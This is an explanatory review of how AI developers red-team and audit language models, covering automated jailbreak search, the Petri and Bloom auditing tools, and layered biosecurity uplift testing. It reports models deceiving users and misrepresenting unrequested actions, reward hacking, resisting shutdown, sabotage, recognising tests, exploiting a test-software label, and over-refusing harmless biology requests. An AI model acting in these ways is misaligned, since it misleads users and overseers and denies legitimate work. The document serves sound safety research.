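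In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead gave an automated search a target for covering all six of their categories of misbehaviour, such as leaking data and misusing tools. They report that it found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, compared with 12 for human experts allowed the same number of queries. This is one experiment on one model, and the two approaches may have differed in time and cost even with equal queries.

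Under their definition of coverage, a category is covered only when at least one prompt in it scores above a set vulnerability threshold. A category in which the model is safe therefore gets the same result as one that nobody has searched. To tell them apart when deciding where to send people, a tester also needs the number of different prompts tried in each.

### Carrying a hypothesis into another domain

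A failure in one domain can suggest where to look in another. Suppose a fictional framing gets a model to give harmful chemistry instructions that it refuses to give when asked directly. One explanation is that the model's safety training doesn't carry over to fiction, in which case the same framing may also produce self-harm advice. Another is that the story happened to avoid chemical terms that normally trigger a refusal, which would give no reason to expect the framing to work for self-harm.

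A tester could separate the two as follows:

1. A specialist in self-harm writes 50 requests that the policy forbids, without adapting the chemistry prompts.
2. The tester sends each request in separate conversations, once directly and once in the fictional framing.
3. The tester also sends it in a non-fictional framing of similar length, in case any long introduction has the same effect.
4. People read the answers without relying on a classifier alone, since some classifiers miss more harmful answers when they are written as stories, as Eiras and colleagues found.
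5. The tester adds legitimate requests, such as a novelist's scene in which someone notices a friend's distress, so that a later repair doesn't block them.

The comparison depends on the requests whose results differ. Suppose nine of the 50 fail only in the fictional framing and one fails only when asked directly. If the framing made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. That is fairly good evidence for the hypothesis, provided the non-fictional framing doesn't produce similar failures. If three fail only in the fictional framing and two only when asked directly, there is little evidence for the hypothesis, although 50 requests are too few to rule out a small effect. If many requests fail both ways, the model has a more basic problem in this domain than how it handles fiction.

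A few failed attempts don't refute the hypothesis either. Ribeiro and Lundberg took tests they had developed on Microsoft's sentiment service and ran them on Google's. Most topics immediately revealed failures, but the immigration tests revealed none. After one more round of suggestions, they found that Google's service labelled "I am an immigrant myself" as negative. They then adapted some of the topics to translation software and again found errors on the same themes.

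The AdaTest++ participants also applied ideas from one topic to another. One concluded that the sentiment service labelled any explanation of a socially stigmatised situation as negative. The participant asked for sentences about people's criminal histories, found eight failures, and then tried the same idea on religion. These were labelling errors, so they don't show how often a framing that works for chemistry also works for self-harm.

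Rastogi and colleagues also saw participants look mainly for evidence that they were right. Two people who suspected that the bot couldn't do arithmetic didn't save the questions it answered correctly. Another asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons, but not for unbiased sentences about Mormons, which would have shown whether merely mentioning the group caused the problem. A tester can reduce this tendency by writing down in advance which results would count against the hypothesis and keeping every answer.

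### How OpenAI and Google choose domains

Developers describe using several of these signals but say little about how they weigh them. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI uses threat modelling to set priorities for a red-teaming campaign. This can draw on early evaluation results in areas where the company expects the model to be more capable, subjects that have caused policy problems before, the wider context, and how people are likely to use the system.

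OpenAI's staff usually make the first selection of what to probe, because they see the evaluation results before anyone else. Outside specialists can then broaden or narrow that selection. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act autonomously or seek power. For DALL·E 3, the company was more concerned with misleading images and bias in how pictures represent people.

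OpenAI also considers how much it trusts existing tests when deciding whether a domain needs human testers. If an established benchmark measures the risk well, specialists can spend their time elsewhere. This is sensible, but if that trust is misplaced, nobody would be looking for what the benchmark misses. Ahmad and colleagues don't describe a case in which a score moved testers from one domain to another.

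Google's 2025 account mostly describes how it directs software. One group of Gemini models attacks the model under test, and other models judge the answers. Google steers both groups with its safety policies, topics in the news or under discussion, and past escalations, which are presumably problems serious enough for staff to refer to more senior colleagues. Policy experts write some of the guidelines, and Gemini drafts others for people to review.

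Of these sources, past escalations direct the search towards known problems, and trending topics direct it towards subjects that an older test set can't contain, such as a newly called election. Google says the system produces thousands of informative examples an hour and has found new kinds of problem before release, but gives no examples of these and doesn't say which source led to them.

If a model has new abilities or performs much better than its predecessor, Google asks outside groups, including subject specialists and a government body, to look for blind spots. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the company's separate assurance team shares only general findings with developers and withholds the prompts, so that they can't train the model to pass those particular tests. A red team could receive a similar summary. Testers who know that a model fails on historical fiction, but haven't seen the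 prompts that showed this, are more likely to write different ones.

### Leaving some time undirected

None of these signals can reveal a harm that no prompt covers. Nobody measured how often GPT-4o imitated its user's voice until a red teamer heard it happen. Even the upper bound in the allocation example can be calculated only for a domain that somebody has already named. A team that assigns all its testers based on the scores will therefore keep returning to subjects that someone has already considered.

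Guidance can also narrow what people look for. Rastogi and colleagues gave the participants testing the sentiment service 13 topics at the start, and observed that they picked from the list instead of exploring openly. These participants created an average of 3.3 folders for topics or subtopics, compared with 5.6 for those who tested the question-answering bot without such a list. The tasks also differed, so the list may not be the only reason. In the CheckList study, a list of abilities helped people find more bugs. A list seems to help people find more failures within the areas it names, so a team needs some testers with a list and some without.

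OpenAI does this in its exploratory campaigns, where the instructions often let red teamers test whatever they choose. Ahmad and colleagues hope that better automated methods will let people concentrate on the most valuable areas and reduce their exposure to disturbing material. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025), a position paper, agrees that automation can help but warns that it could leave fewer opportunities to expand and strengthen the human side of the work. Testers who only check a machine's suggestions may get little practice at coming up with their own ideas.

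Neither OpenAI nor Google says how much of its testers' time it leaves undirected. A team should set that share before a campaign starts, because there will always be another domain with a worrying score to assign testers to. It should also judge those hours by something other than the number of failures found. A tester who spends a week on one failure of a kind that no prompt covers gives the automated evaluation something new to measure, while a colleague who adds 30 examples of a known kind does not.

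## Using AI agents to find failures and to measure them: Petri and Bloom

In 2025, Anthropic released two open-source tools, Petri in October for finding failures and Bloom in December for measuring them. Both use AI agents, which are language models that plan and act over many steps, for much of the work.

### How Petri searches

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a system of three models. The target is the model under test, the auditor talks to it, and the judge scores the conversation. A researcher first writes the auditor instructions in ordinary language that describe a scenario and something to look for. In one example, the auditor plays a hospital patient who believes their doctor is poisoning them through a drip.

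The auditor invents the patient's details, writes a system prompt for the target and starts the conversation. It can give the target imaginary software tools, such as an email account, and make up what those tools return. If the target refuses a request, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach. It can also write the opening words of the target's reply if the model's provider allows it.

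The judge first picks out relevant quotations and then writes a summary. Anthropic found that this order makes the judge less likely to invent details. The judge scores the conversation on 36 dimensions, including deception of the user and encouragement of delusions. Researchers sort the transcripts by score and read the most worrying ones.

Rolling back helps Petri find failures but makes it unsuitable for counting them, because the auditor chooses each approach after seeing the previous one fail. The search can also miss failures. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an earlier Anthropic agent, which also red-teamed models through many parallel conversations, found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

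### The launch study

Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 sets of instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, so each target had 555 conversations and 2,775 scores on each dimension. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the safest results on most dimensions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic called concerning, most often in extreme scenarios.

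Anthropic's chart scores models from 0 to 1 for encouraging delusions. The worst models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 3, score about 0.02, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores about 0.002. Each score is an average over all 111 scenarios, many of which have nothing to do with delusions, so a model that scores 0.02 could still fail nearly every time a user is deluded. For example, a model that got the worst possible score in three scenarios and a perfect score in the other 108 would average 0.027. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful for comparing models but rarely mean much in absolute terms.

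The choice of judge and auditor also affected the results. As a judge, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but mostly agreed with them about other companies' models. As an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook itself for the target in about 10% of conversations. Averaging over 25 combinations reduces the influence of any one model but doesn't remove errors the models share.

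Anthropic also investigated why some targets had tried, without being asked, to report a fictional employer's wrongdoing to outsiders. Researchers read transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, picked out four features of the scenarios that might explain this, and changed each in turn across several models. The models reported less often when they had less autonomy, when the company's leaders weren't involved, and when nothing wrong had happened. Dramatic hints of a cover-up had a measurable effect on only two models. Some models still reported a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents said it was harmless. Anthropic suspects these models were playing a part in what looked like a story.

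People had to supply the scenario ideas here, which Anthropic counts among Petri's limits. The models wrote good variations on a scenario but were poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch. The auditor also can't convincingly simulate complicated software, and the judge may miss subtle misbehaviour or flag something benign. Anthropic recommends reading a sample of transcripts by hand before relying on the scores in a new domain.

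### Petri 2.0 and more realistic scenarios

Another limit is that the target may notice that the conversation isn't real, and may then behave better than it would with a real user. Some simulated emails were dated 2024, before the end of the target's training data. The auditor also had a recognisable style. It used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in a large collection of real chats, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message.

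Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181, and two measures against this problem. First, a classifier checks each of the auditor's actions and triggers a rewrite if the action seems implausible. Second, Anthropic edited the old instructions by hand, for example by adding concrete names and places and making opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious.

Anthropic tested both measures on ten targets. On Claude models, the median drop in recognised tests was 21.7% with the edited instructions, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both. These are relative reductions, so a model that had recognised 20% of its tests would still recognise about 10.5% with both measures in place. The figures count only cases in which the model stated in its reasoning that it was being tested. Anthropic expects unspoken recognition to fall too but has no firm evidence of how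 much.

As a side effect of the changes, several targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Researchers who read the transcripts found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among more mundane material. A lower score after a realism fix can therefore look like an improvement in safety when the test has become weaker.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results across the full set of 181 scenarios. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. The transcripts behind its score showed a pattern in which it did something nobody had asked for, then misrepresented it when questioned. To measure how common that pattern is, a researcher would need many scenarios designed to bring it out.

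### Bloom's four stages

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool for that job. The researcher writes a configuration file that describes one behaviour and sets the number of scenarios, the length of the conversations and the models to use. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and any example transcripts, and writes an explanation of what the behaviour is and how it arises.
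2. **Ideation.** A model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt for the target.
3. **Rollout.** An agent acts out every scenario with the target, playing the user and simulating any tools. One such conversation is called a rollout.
4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each rollout from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behaviour, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

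Gupta and colleagues count a rollout as showing the behaviour if it scores at least 7. They call the share of rollouts that reach this score the elicitation rate, which is the failure rate for that set of scenarios. Bloom doesn't roll conversations back, so each scenario gives one result.

A person still has to decide how varied the scenarios should be. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a suite of 50 rollouts contains ten distinct scenarios, with five versions of each. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier example of 700 prompts, the design effect is 1.8 and the 50 rollouts carry about as much information as 28 independent ones.

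### From a Petri transcript to a Bloom suite: an illustration

The example below follows delusional sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's delusions. The patient scenario and the Bloom settings are Anthropic's, but the conversations and results are hypothetical. Bold type marks each human decision.

1. **A researcher decides what to look for.** She suspects that a chatbot encourages delusions and gives Petri the instructions about the patient who fears poisoning.
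2. The auditor plays the patient. At first the target suggests speaking to another doctor. The auditor rolls back and introduces the suspicion more gradually, and this time the target tells the patient that the doctor is poisoning them. The judge's score puts the transcript near the top of the list.
3. **She decides whether it is a failure.** The target couldn't know that the patient was wrong, so it was right to take the complaint seriously. She counts the answer as a failure because it confirmed the poisoning without evidence. She also checks that the auditor didn't write the start of that answer.
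4. **She decides how broadly to define the behaviour.** A test about doctors and drips would say little about other users. Gupta and colleagues' definition covers an AI that validates and worsens fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of grounding the conversation in reality. Being poisoned is not fantastical, so she adds that confirming an unsupported suspicion also counts.
5. **She chooses the settings.** She uses two example transcripts, 100 scenarios and five turns per conversation, and doesn't let the target reason before it answers. This last choice matters, because Gupta and colleagues found that reasoning can noticeably change the results.
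6. Bloom's models write the scenarios. In one, the user claims to communicate with a pet by telepathy. **She decides which scenarios to keep,** and replaces a few in which the user only describes an ordinary religious belief.
7. The rollout agent holds the 100 conversations and the judge scores them. Twenty score 7 or more, and another ten score 6. **She has already decided where to draw the line.** At 7 the failure rate is 20%, but at 6 it would have been 30%.
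8. **She decides what to do about it.** She reads the failures, asks for a repair, and keeps the configuration file so that she can run the same kind of test on the repaired model.

The 20% applies only to these invented scenarios, not to deluded users in general.

### How Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom

Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours: delusional sycophancy, carrying out sabotage when instructed, resisting shutdown, and favouring themselves when asked to judge. For each model and behaviour they ran three suites of 100 rollouts, with Claude Opus 4.1 in every role except the target's. The three suites usually gave similar rates, so the measurement is fairly repeatable with the same models and settings, but this doesn't rule out bias in the test.

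Nobody knows the true rate of such behaviour in a model, so Bloom's measurements could not be checked against it. Instead, Gupta and colleagues made ten altered models by giving Claude system prompts that told it to behave in odd ways, such as flattering the user or becoming ever more cheerful. They hid these prompts from the rollout agent and the judge, and ran 50 rollouts per suite on each altered model and its normal counterpart. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one in nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion, where transcripts showed that normal Claude promoted itself about as much as the altered version.

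This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a pronounced behaviour, but the test was easy. The system prompts used the same descriptions that Bloom was given, so the altered models were doing exactly what Bloom was set up to measure. Differences between two released models may be much smaller, and their behaviour may not match a description as closely.

To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, where 1 means that the model ranked the transcripts in the same order as the researchers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second at 0.75. Because there were only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for Opus 4.1's correlation is wide, from roughly 0.75 to 0.92.

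A high correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate failure rate. A judge that gave every transcript one point too many would still rank the transcripts correctly, but it would push all the 6s over the threshold. Gupta and colleagues found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the low and high ends of the scale, which matters more for a threshold. But the study had only about three transcripts per behaviour, so a researcher measuring delusional sycophancy would still need to label some of her own.

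The comparison between judges also wasn't quite fair, because Gupta and colleagues had improved the judge's instructions by correcting mistakes that Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 made. They acknowledge that this probably helped those two models rank highest. Another judge might do as well with instructions that corrected its own mistakes.

### The model that runs the conversation

The rollout agent can change the result even when the scenarios and judge stay the same. Gupta and colleagues gave four agents identical scenarios for three of the altered models. For the model that became more and more cheerful, the gap between the altered and normal versions was about one point with GPT-5 as the agent and about six with the others. A researcher using only GPT-5 might have concluded that the two versions barely differed.

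Two suites for the same behaviour can also differ considerably if different models write their scenarios. When Gupta and colleagues asked models for questions to test political bias, GPT-5 wrote almost entirely neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model did.

Rankings were usually more stable than rates. In tests of whether four Claude models favoured themselves, Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under nearly all settings, but the order of the other three changed considerably with how much reasoning Bloom's own models did. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask users to publish the configuration file with every result.

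Bloom also has limits that a better agent wouldn't remove. It suits matters of judgement such as sycophancy, but a judge model may not be able to tell whether code works or whether a difficult proof is correct. Simulated tools can't reproduce the consequences of real ones. Only single-turn tests with fixed prompts guarantee that every target receives the same words.

### Later versions and independent tests

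In May 2026 Anthropic released Petri 3.0 and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, so that outsiders would see the results as neutral. By then Anthropic had used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute had made it a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. An add-on called *Dish* runs the target model inside a coding agent's real software, with its actual system prompt and tools, which removes some of the signs of a simulation.

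Bloom now runs on Petri. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* includes more than 20 built-in behaviours to test for, such as delusional sycophancy, and lets users edit the generated scenarios before a run. Its judge also scores how realistic each scenario was and whether the target recognised that it was being tested. In Petri itself, the realism filter is off by default, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, so two studies that both report using Petri may differ in whether they used the filter.

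Researchers outside Anthropic have made other choices that affect the scores. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used 101 of Petri's 173 scenarios and eight of its 38 dimensions. It makes sense to leave out dimensions such as how funny the target is, but the paper also kept only dimensions on which models differed, which could make the models look further apart than they would on the full set. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare ways of filtering training data. One method reduced concerning behaviour in conversations of up to 30 turns, but the benefit disappeared when the limit was ten.

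*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of auditor affects the results. Two auditors each tested two targets on coding tasks, with 20 conversations per combination. Three judges scored the conversations from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, for reward hacking (using an unintended workaround on an impossible task) and sycophancy (supporting a bad change to the code under pressure from the user).

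| Behaviour | Auditor | Score for DeepSeek V4 Flash | Score for Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.5 | 3.85 | 4.78 |
| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.70 | 3.35 |
| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | 7.40 | 2.35 |

DeepSeek's model scored higher for sycophancy with both auditors, but the gap was 2.35 points with one and 5.05 with the other. For reward hacking, changing the auditor made more difference than changing the target.

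Giving the auditor background material had an even larger effect. When Grok 4.5 audited itself for reward hacking, the average score fell from 4.78 to 1.32 if the auditor could look at a real software project for inspiration. It rose to 9.07 if the auditor instead received a related benchmark's abstract and transcripts of the target on that benchmark. The abstract alone produced most of that rise, and the rise did not recur when the researchers used differently worded scenarios. The score may have fallen because the software project made the auditor less inventive, or because the target behaves better in realistic settings, but the experiment doesn't show which. Slater and colleagues advise trying several auditors in a pilot before running a full study.

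Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *When No Benchmark Exists*. They ran Petri 2.0 on ordinary models and on copies altered to remove their tendency to refuse. With reliable auditors and judges, Petri's general score for concerning behaviour ranked a randomly chosen run of an altered model as worse than one of an ordinary model more than 99% of the time. As with Bloom's altered models, the difference between the models was large, and the test used only eight scenarios.

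Gautam and colleagues also found that an auditor that is good at finding failures can be bad at measuring differences between models. In their own tool, SimpleAudit, GPT-5 as auditor made even the safer models fail so often that the differences between models largely disappeared. A weak auditor can't reveal those differences either, because it doesn't apply enough pressure. They recommend an auditor whose ability suits the models being compared.

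Bloom's extensions raise the same issue. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) makes several attempts at each scenario, uses the scores from earlier attempts to improve later ones, and steers the target's answers towards the behaviour. That should help a researcher find rare failures, but the resulting failure rate isn't comparable with one from ordinary Bloom. A team can search with its strongest auditor, then measure with a suitable auditor, judge and set of scenarios that stay the same for every model it compares.

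*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) adds human review between finding failures and measuring them. Its benchmark combines scenarios from Bloom, failures that Petri found and cases written by hand. People reviewed every machine-generated scenario for realism, difficulty and fit with the behaviour being tested before adding it to the benchmark. Then 100 recruited participants rated the scenarios for realism, with five ratings per scenario.

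## Combining the layers before a release: dangerous biological information

A judge model can usually detect sycophancy from the conversation alone. Judging whether an answer would help someone make a biological weapon is much harder, because that depends on whether the answer is correct, whether the person could have found it elsewhere and whether they could carry it out in a laboratory. Developers want to know the model's uplift, meaning how much it improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other available tools, such as a search engine. No single kind of test measures uplift both well and quickly, so developers combine several before a release.

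### Anthropic's biology red teaming of 2023

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early project of this kind. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts to test whether its model could produce harmful biological information.

They began with a threat model covering which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the answers would have to be. Causing harm often takes many accurate pieces of information, so one alarming answer is weak evidence of danger. The experts then learned to converse with the model and jailbreak it, and assessed its answers. They used a secure interface without the public product's monitoring.

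In most of the areas studied, the model seldom gave expert-level answers, but in some it often did. Larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic judged that, without mitigations, such models could help a malicious person work faster than with the internet alone. It thought this effect was probably small at the time but feared real danger within two to three years. Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't check these judgements against prompts or failure rates.

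The project led to changes in training and to filters that make it harder to collect several pieces of expert information in a row. Anthropic also wanted to turn the experts' knowledge into automated evaluations that it could rerun on later models. It proposed an experiment to repeat with each generation of models, measuring how much faster someone can get towards causing harm with a model than with a search engine.

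By 2025, Anthropic was testing Claude Opus 4 with virology tasks, questions about bioweapons, expert red teaming and trials with human participants. It could not rule out uplift, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. That fits the 2023 forecast, but failing to rule out uplift is weaker evidence than finding it. Anthropic also made both the forecast and the assessment.

### Four layers of testing

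The table puts these kinds of test in a simplified order. Developers often run several at once.

| Layer | Result that calls for the next layer | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of knowledge and tasks | The model scores about as well as specialists, or refuses too often to tell | Specialists' time to write questions and supply comparison scores; reruns are cheap | Overstates danger, because a novice may be unable to use what the model knows |
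| Expert red teaming | Specialists obtain accurate help with steps that novices find hard | More than 100 hours from scarce specialists | Misses routes that these specialists don't try |
| Tests of safeguards | Harmful help still gets through, and nobody knows how much it is worth to a novice | Computing power and outside testing firms | Understates danger, because it covers only attacks that someone has tried |
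| Trials with human participants | None; the results help to interpret the other layers | Months of laboratory time and many participants | Misses moderate effects, and describes models that are already old |

A false alarm in the first layer wastes some experts' time or leads to safeguards the model didn't need. False reassurance is worse, because it can end the inquiry before any expert has examined the model. That is a good reason to set the first thresholds low.

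### Automated tests of GPT-6 Astra

A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, published with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives detailed figures for the first layer.

OpenAI classes a model as High in biology if it can "provide meaningful assistance to 'novice' actors to create known severe threats". The next level, Critical, applies if the model can "uplift an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

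Automated tests can't measure either of these directly. OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning to work in a laboratory, especially gaining the know-how that comes from doing experiments and fixing failed ones. It therefore gave Astra four automated tests of such knowledge.

| Test | Questions | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score if every refusal counts as correct |
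|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Software can rerun these tests, but their thresholds are based on how human experts performed. For the two protocol tests and the virology test, OpenAI used roughly the 80th percentile of specialists' scores. The groups were small, with 36 virologists, 19 scientists for the published protocols and 12 for the unpublished ones. For the tacit-knowledge test, the threshold is the score experts would get as a group if their most common answer to each question counted as the group's answer.

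The result of the tacit-knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. Astra scored below the threshold when refusals counted as wrong, and above it when OpenAI counted them as correct. Judging from the scores, the model refused about 16 of the 60 questions and answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, or 86%. It would therefore also have exceeded the threshold if OpenAI had left out the refused questions. Counting refusals as wrong would make a model look safer simply because it had learned to refuse. OpenAI could have avoided guessing what the model knew by running the four tests on a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse, as it did for several tests at the Critical level.

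Astra scored above OpenAI's thresholds on three of the four tests but fell short on published protocols, even with every refusal counted in its favour. OpenAI chose caution and treated Astra as High, although it suspects that two of those three tests are saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to tell them apart. It added that laboratory studies with people might eventually change the conclusion. Both the thresholds and the number of tests that must agree are OpenAI's own judgement.

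Astra scored below the Critical threshold on all four current tests of biological design. In one, it ranked variants of a viral shell by how well they would assemble, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below the threshold of 0.600. The other three tests are new and use unpublished experimental data, so a model can't have memorised the answers. OpenAI set the thresholds for these three tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls the thresholds preliminary. It doesn't say whether it set them before seeing Astra's scores.

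Low scores need checking too. On a test that OpenAI has now retired, models had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target, without being told there was only one. Astra scored 0%. Picking one protein at random would score about 20%, so the zero probably reflects how Astra approached the task more than how much biology it knows. When staff read transcripts from earlier versions of the model, they found that some had worked out the number of correct answers from a label left in the test software.

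### What the specialists added

OpenAI mentions red teaming among its biology tests but reports few results from it. The most detailed expert evidence in the card comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks and had access to Astra before its release.

SecureBio combined automated tests with manual assessment. Astra scored 57.8% on the group's virology test, excluding refused questions, which was the highest score the group had seen. It did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test about human pathogens, but worse on another biology test, where it scored 61.6% against Sol's 67.6%. A developer that ran only the virology test would therefore have overestimated the gain.

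One result shows why a person should read the best answers as well as the worst. In a test of evading biosecurity screening, Astra's helpful-only version gave the first answer to receive full marks from SecureBio on both criteria, although the average score barely rose, from 0.726 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.728. SecureBio's experts then found possible problems with the answer's efficiency and reliability, and neither SecureBio nor OpenAI claims to know whether the method would work in practice.

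Anthropic's recent assessments have also shifted towards measuring how much models help experts. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons. Its tests of Mythos 5.1, some automated and some run by people, therefore focused on whether the model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test Anthropic used for this question dated from May 2026, at least two model releases before Mythos 5.1.

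Anthropic has changed how it reaches a verdict when results conflict. *Section 2*, a summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the company's February 2026 policy relies less on thresholds that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. This lets Anthropic consider a worrying expert report even if every score is below its threshold. It also makes the verdict harder for outsiders to predict or check, because two reasonable people could weigh the same results differently.

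### Testing the safeguards

A developer that treats a model as dangerous without safeguards has to find out how much dangerous help the safeguards let through. OpenAI and SecureBio both measured this for Astra and got quite different figures.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safe response to severe requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: harmless requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
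| SecureBio: refusal of requests it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

OpenAI tested the model alone, while SecureBio tested it with safeguards. The safeguards should have raised SecureBio's refusal rate, so they can't explain why it is lower. More likely, the two used different requests and set different thresholds for what counts as dangerous. SecureBio had noted that the answers GPT-5.6 Sol gives instead of refusing vary a good deal in risk, so some of the remaining 17.1% may be fairly harmless. OpenAI doesn't reconcile the two results in the card.

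In both sets of figures, Astra refuses more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also more legitimate ones, which is a real drawback for biologists. On SecureBio's test, Astra blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI says it worries more about repeated, tailored help than about a single harmful answer, because it expects an attacker to need help with many steps. Anthropic's experts reasoned similarly in 2023. Suppose someone needs five separate answers and the system refuses each request 83% of the time. If each try is independent, the chance of getting all five answers is about one in 7,000 with one try per answer and about 43% with ten. The refusal rate therefore protects people only if the developer also notices and stops someone who keeps trying. OpenAI restricts or bans accounts for this.

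The safeguards also need to fail on different requests. Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful answers will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same answers. OpenAI says it trained Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason, though it gives no figure for how often both fail together.

OpenAI looked for jailbreaks by rerunning known ones, trying systematic variations and having software search for new ones. One part of this automated red teaming took an estimated 200,000 hours on graphics processors, or about eight days on 1,000 of them, counting only the computing that Astra itself needed. Four outside firms also tested the safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks for hacking tasks. Its testers could read the model's reasoning and the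 internal safeguard policies, which the card describes as a significant advantage. The internal findings therefore make the outside firms' result weaker evidence of safety.

A developer can also release one model with different safeguards for different people. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes a model for general use that blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic released the same model without the relevant safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, only to a small number of trusted partners. Tests of Fable 5's safeguards can't show whether Mythos 5 is safe to release, since that depends on who Anthropic gives it to.

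### A randomised trial in a laboratory

The first three layers measure what a model can do or will say. Learning whether people achieve more with the model requires giving it to some people and withholding it from others.

Anthropic ran a small trial of this kind for Claude Opus 4. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined. Groups this small can reveal only large differences, and a good plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out.

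Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical work instead. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

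From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from. The participants worked about 22,600 hours in total, roughly 150 times the hours experts spent on Anthropic's 2023 project.

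The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no language models (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. On the easiest task, growing cells, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference is suggestive, but it wasn't statistically significant either.

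After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues decided to also combine the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore reduce the chance of success by about a quarter, or raise it to more than two and a half times what it would otherwise be. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because they did not plan it in advance.

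The trial's planners expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to finish, but far fewer did. At the actual completion rates, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, for instance from 6.6% to about 12%. A failure to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Partial progress suggests a modest benefit. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the language-model group than in the other group succeeded. In the statistical model, the probability of a positive effect was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. People who got further in eight weeks might have finished with more time, but the trial was too short to test this.

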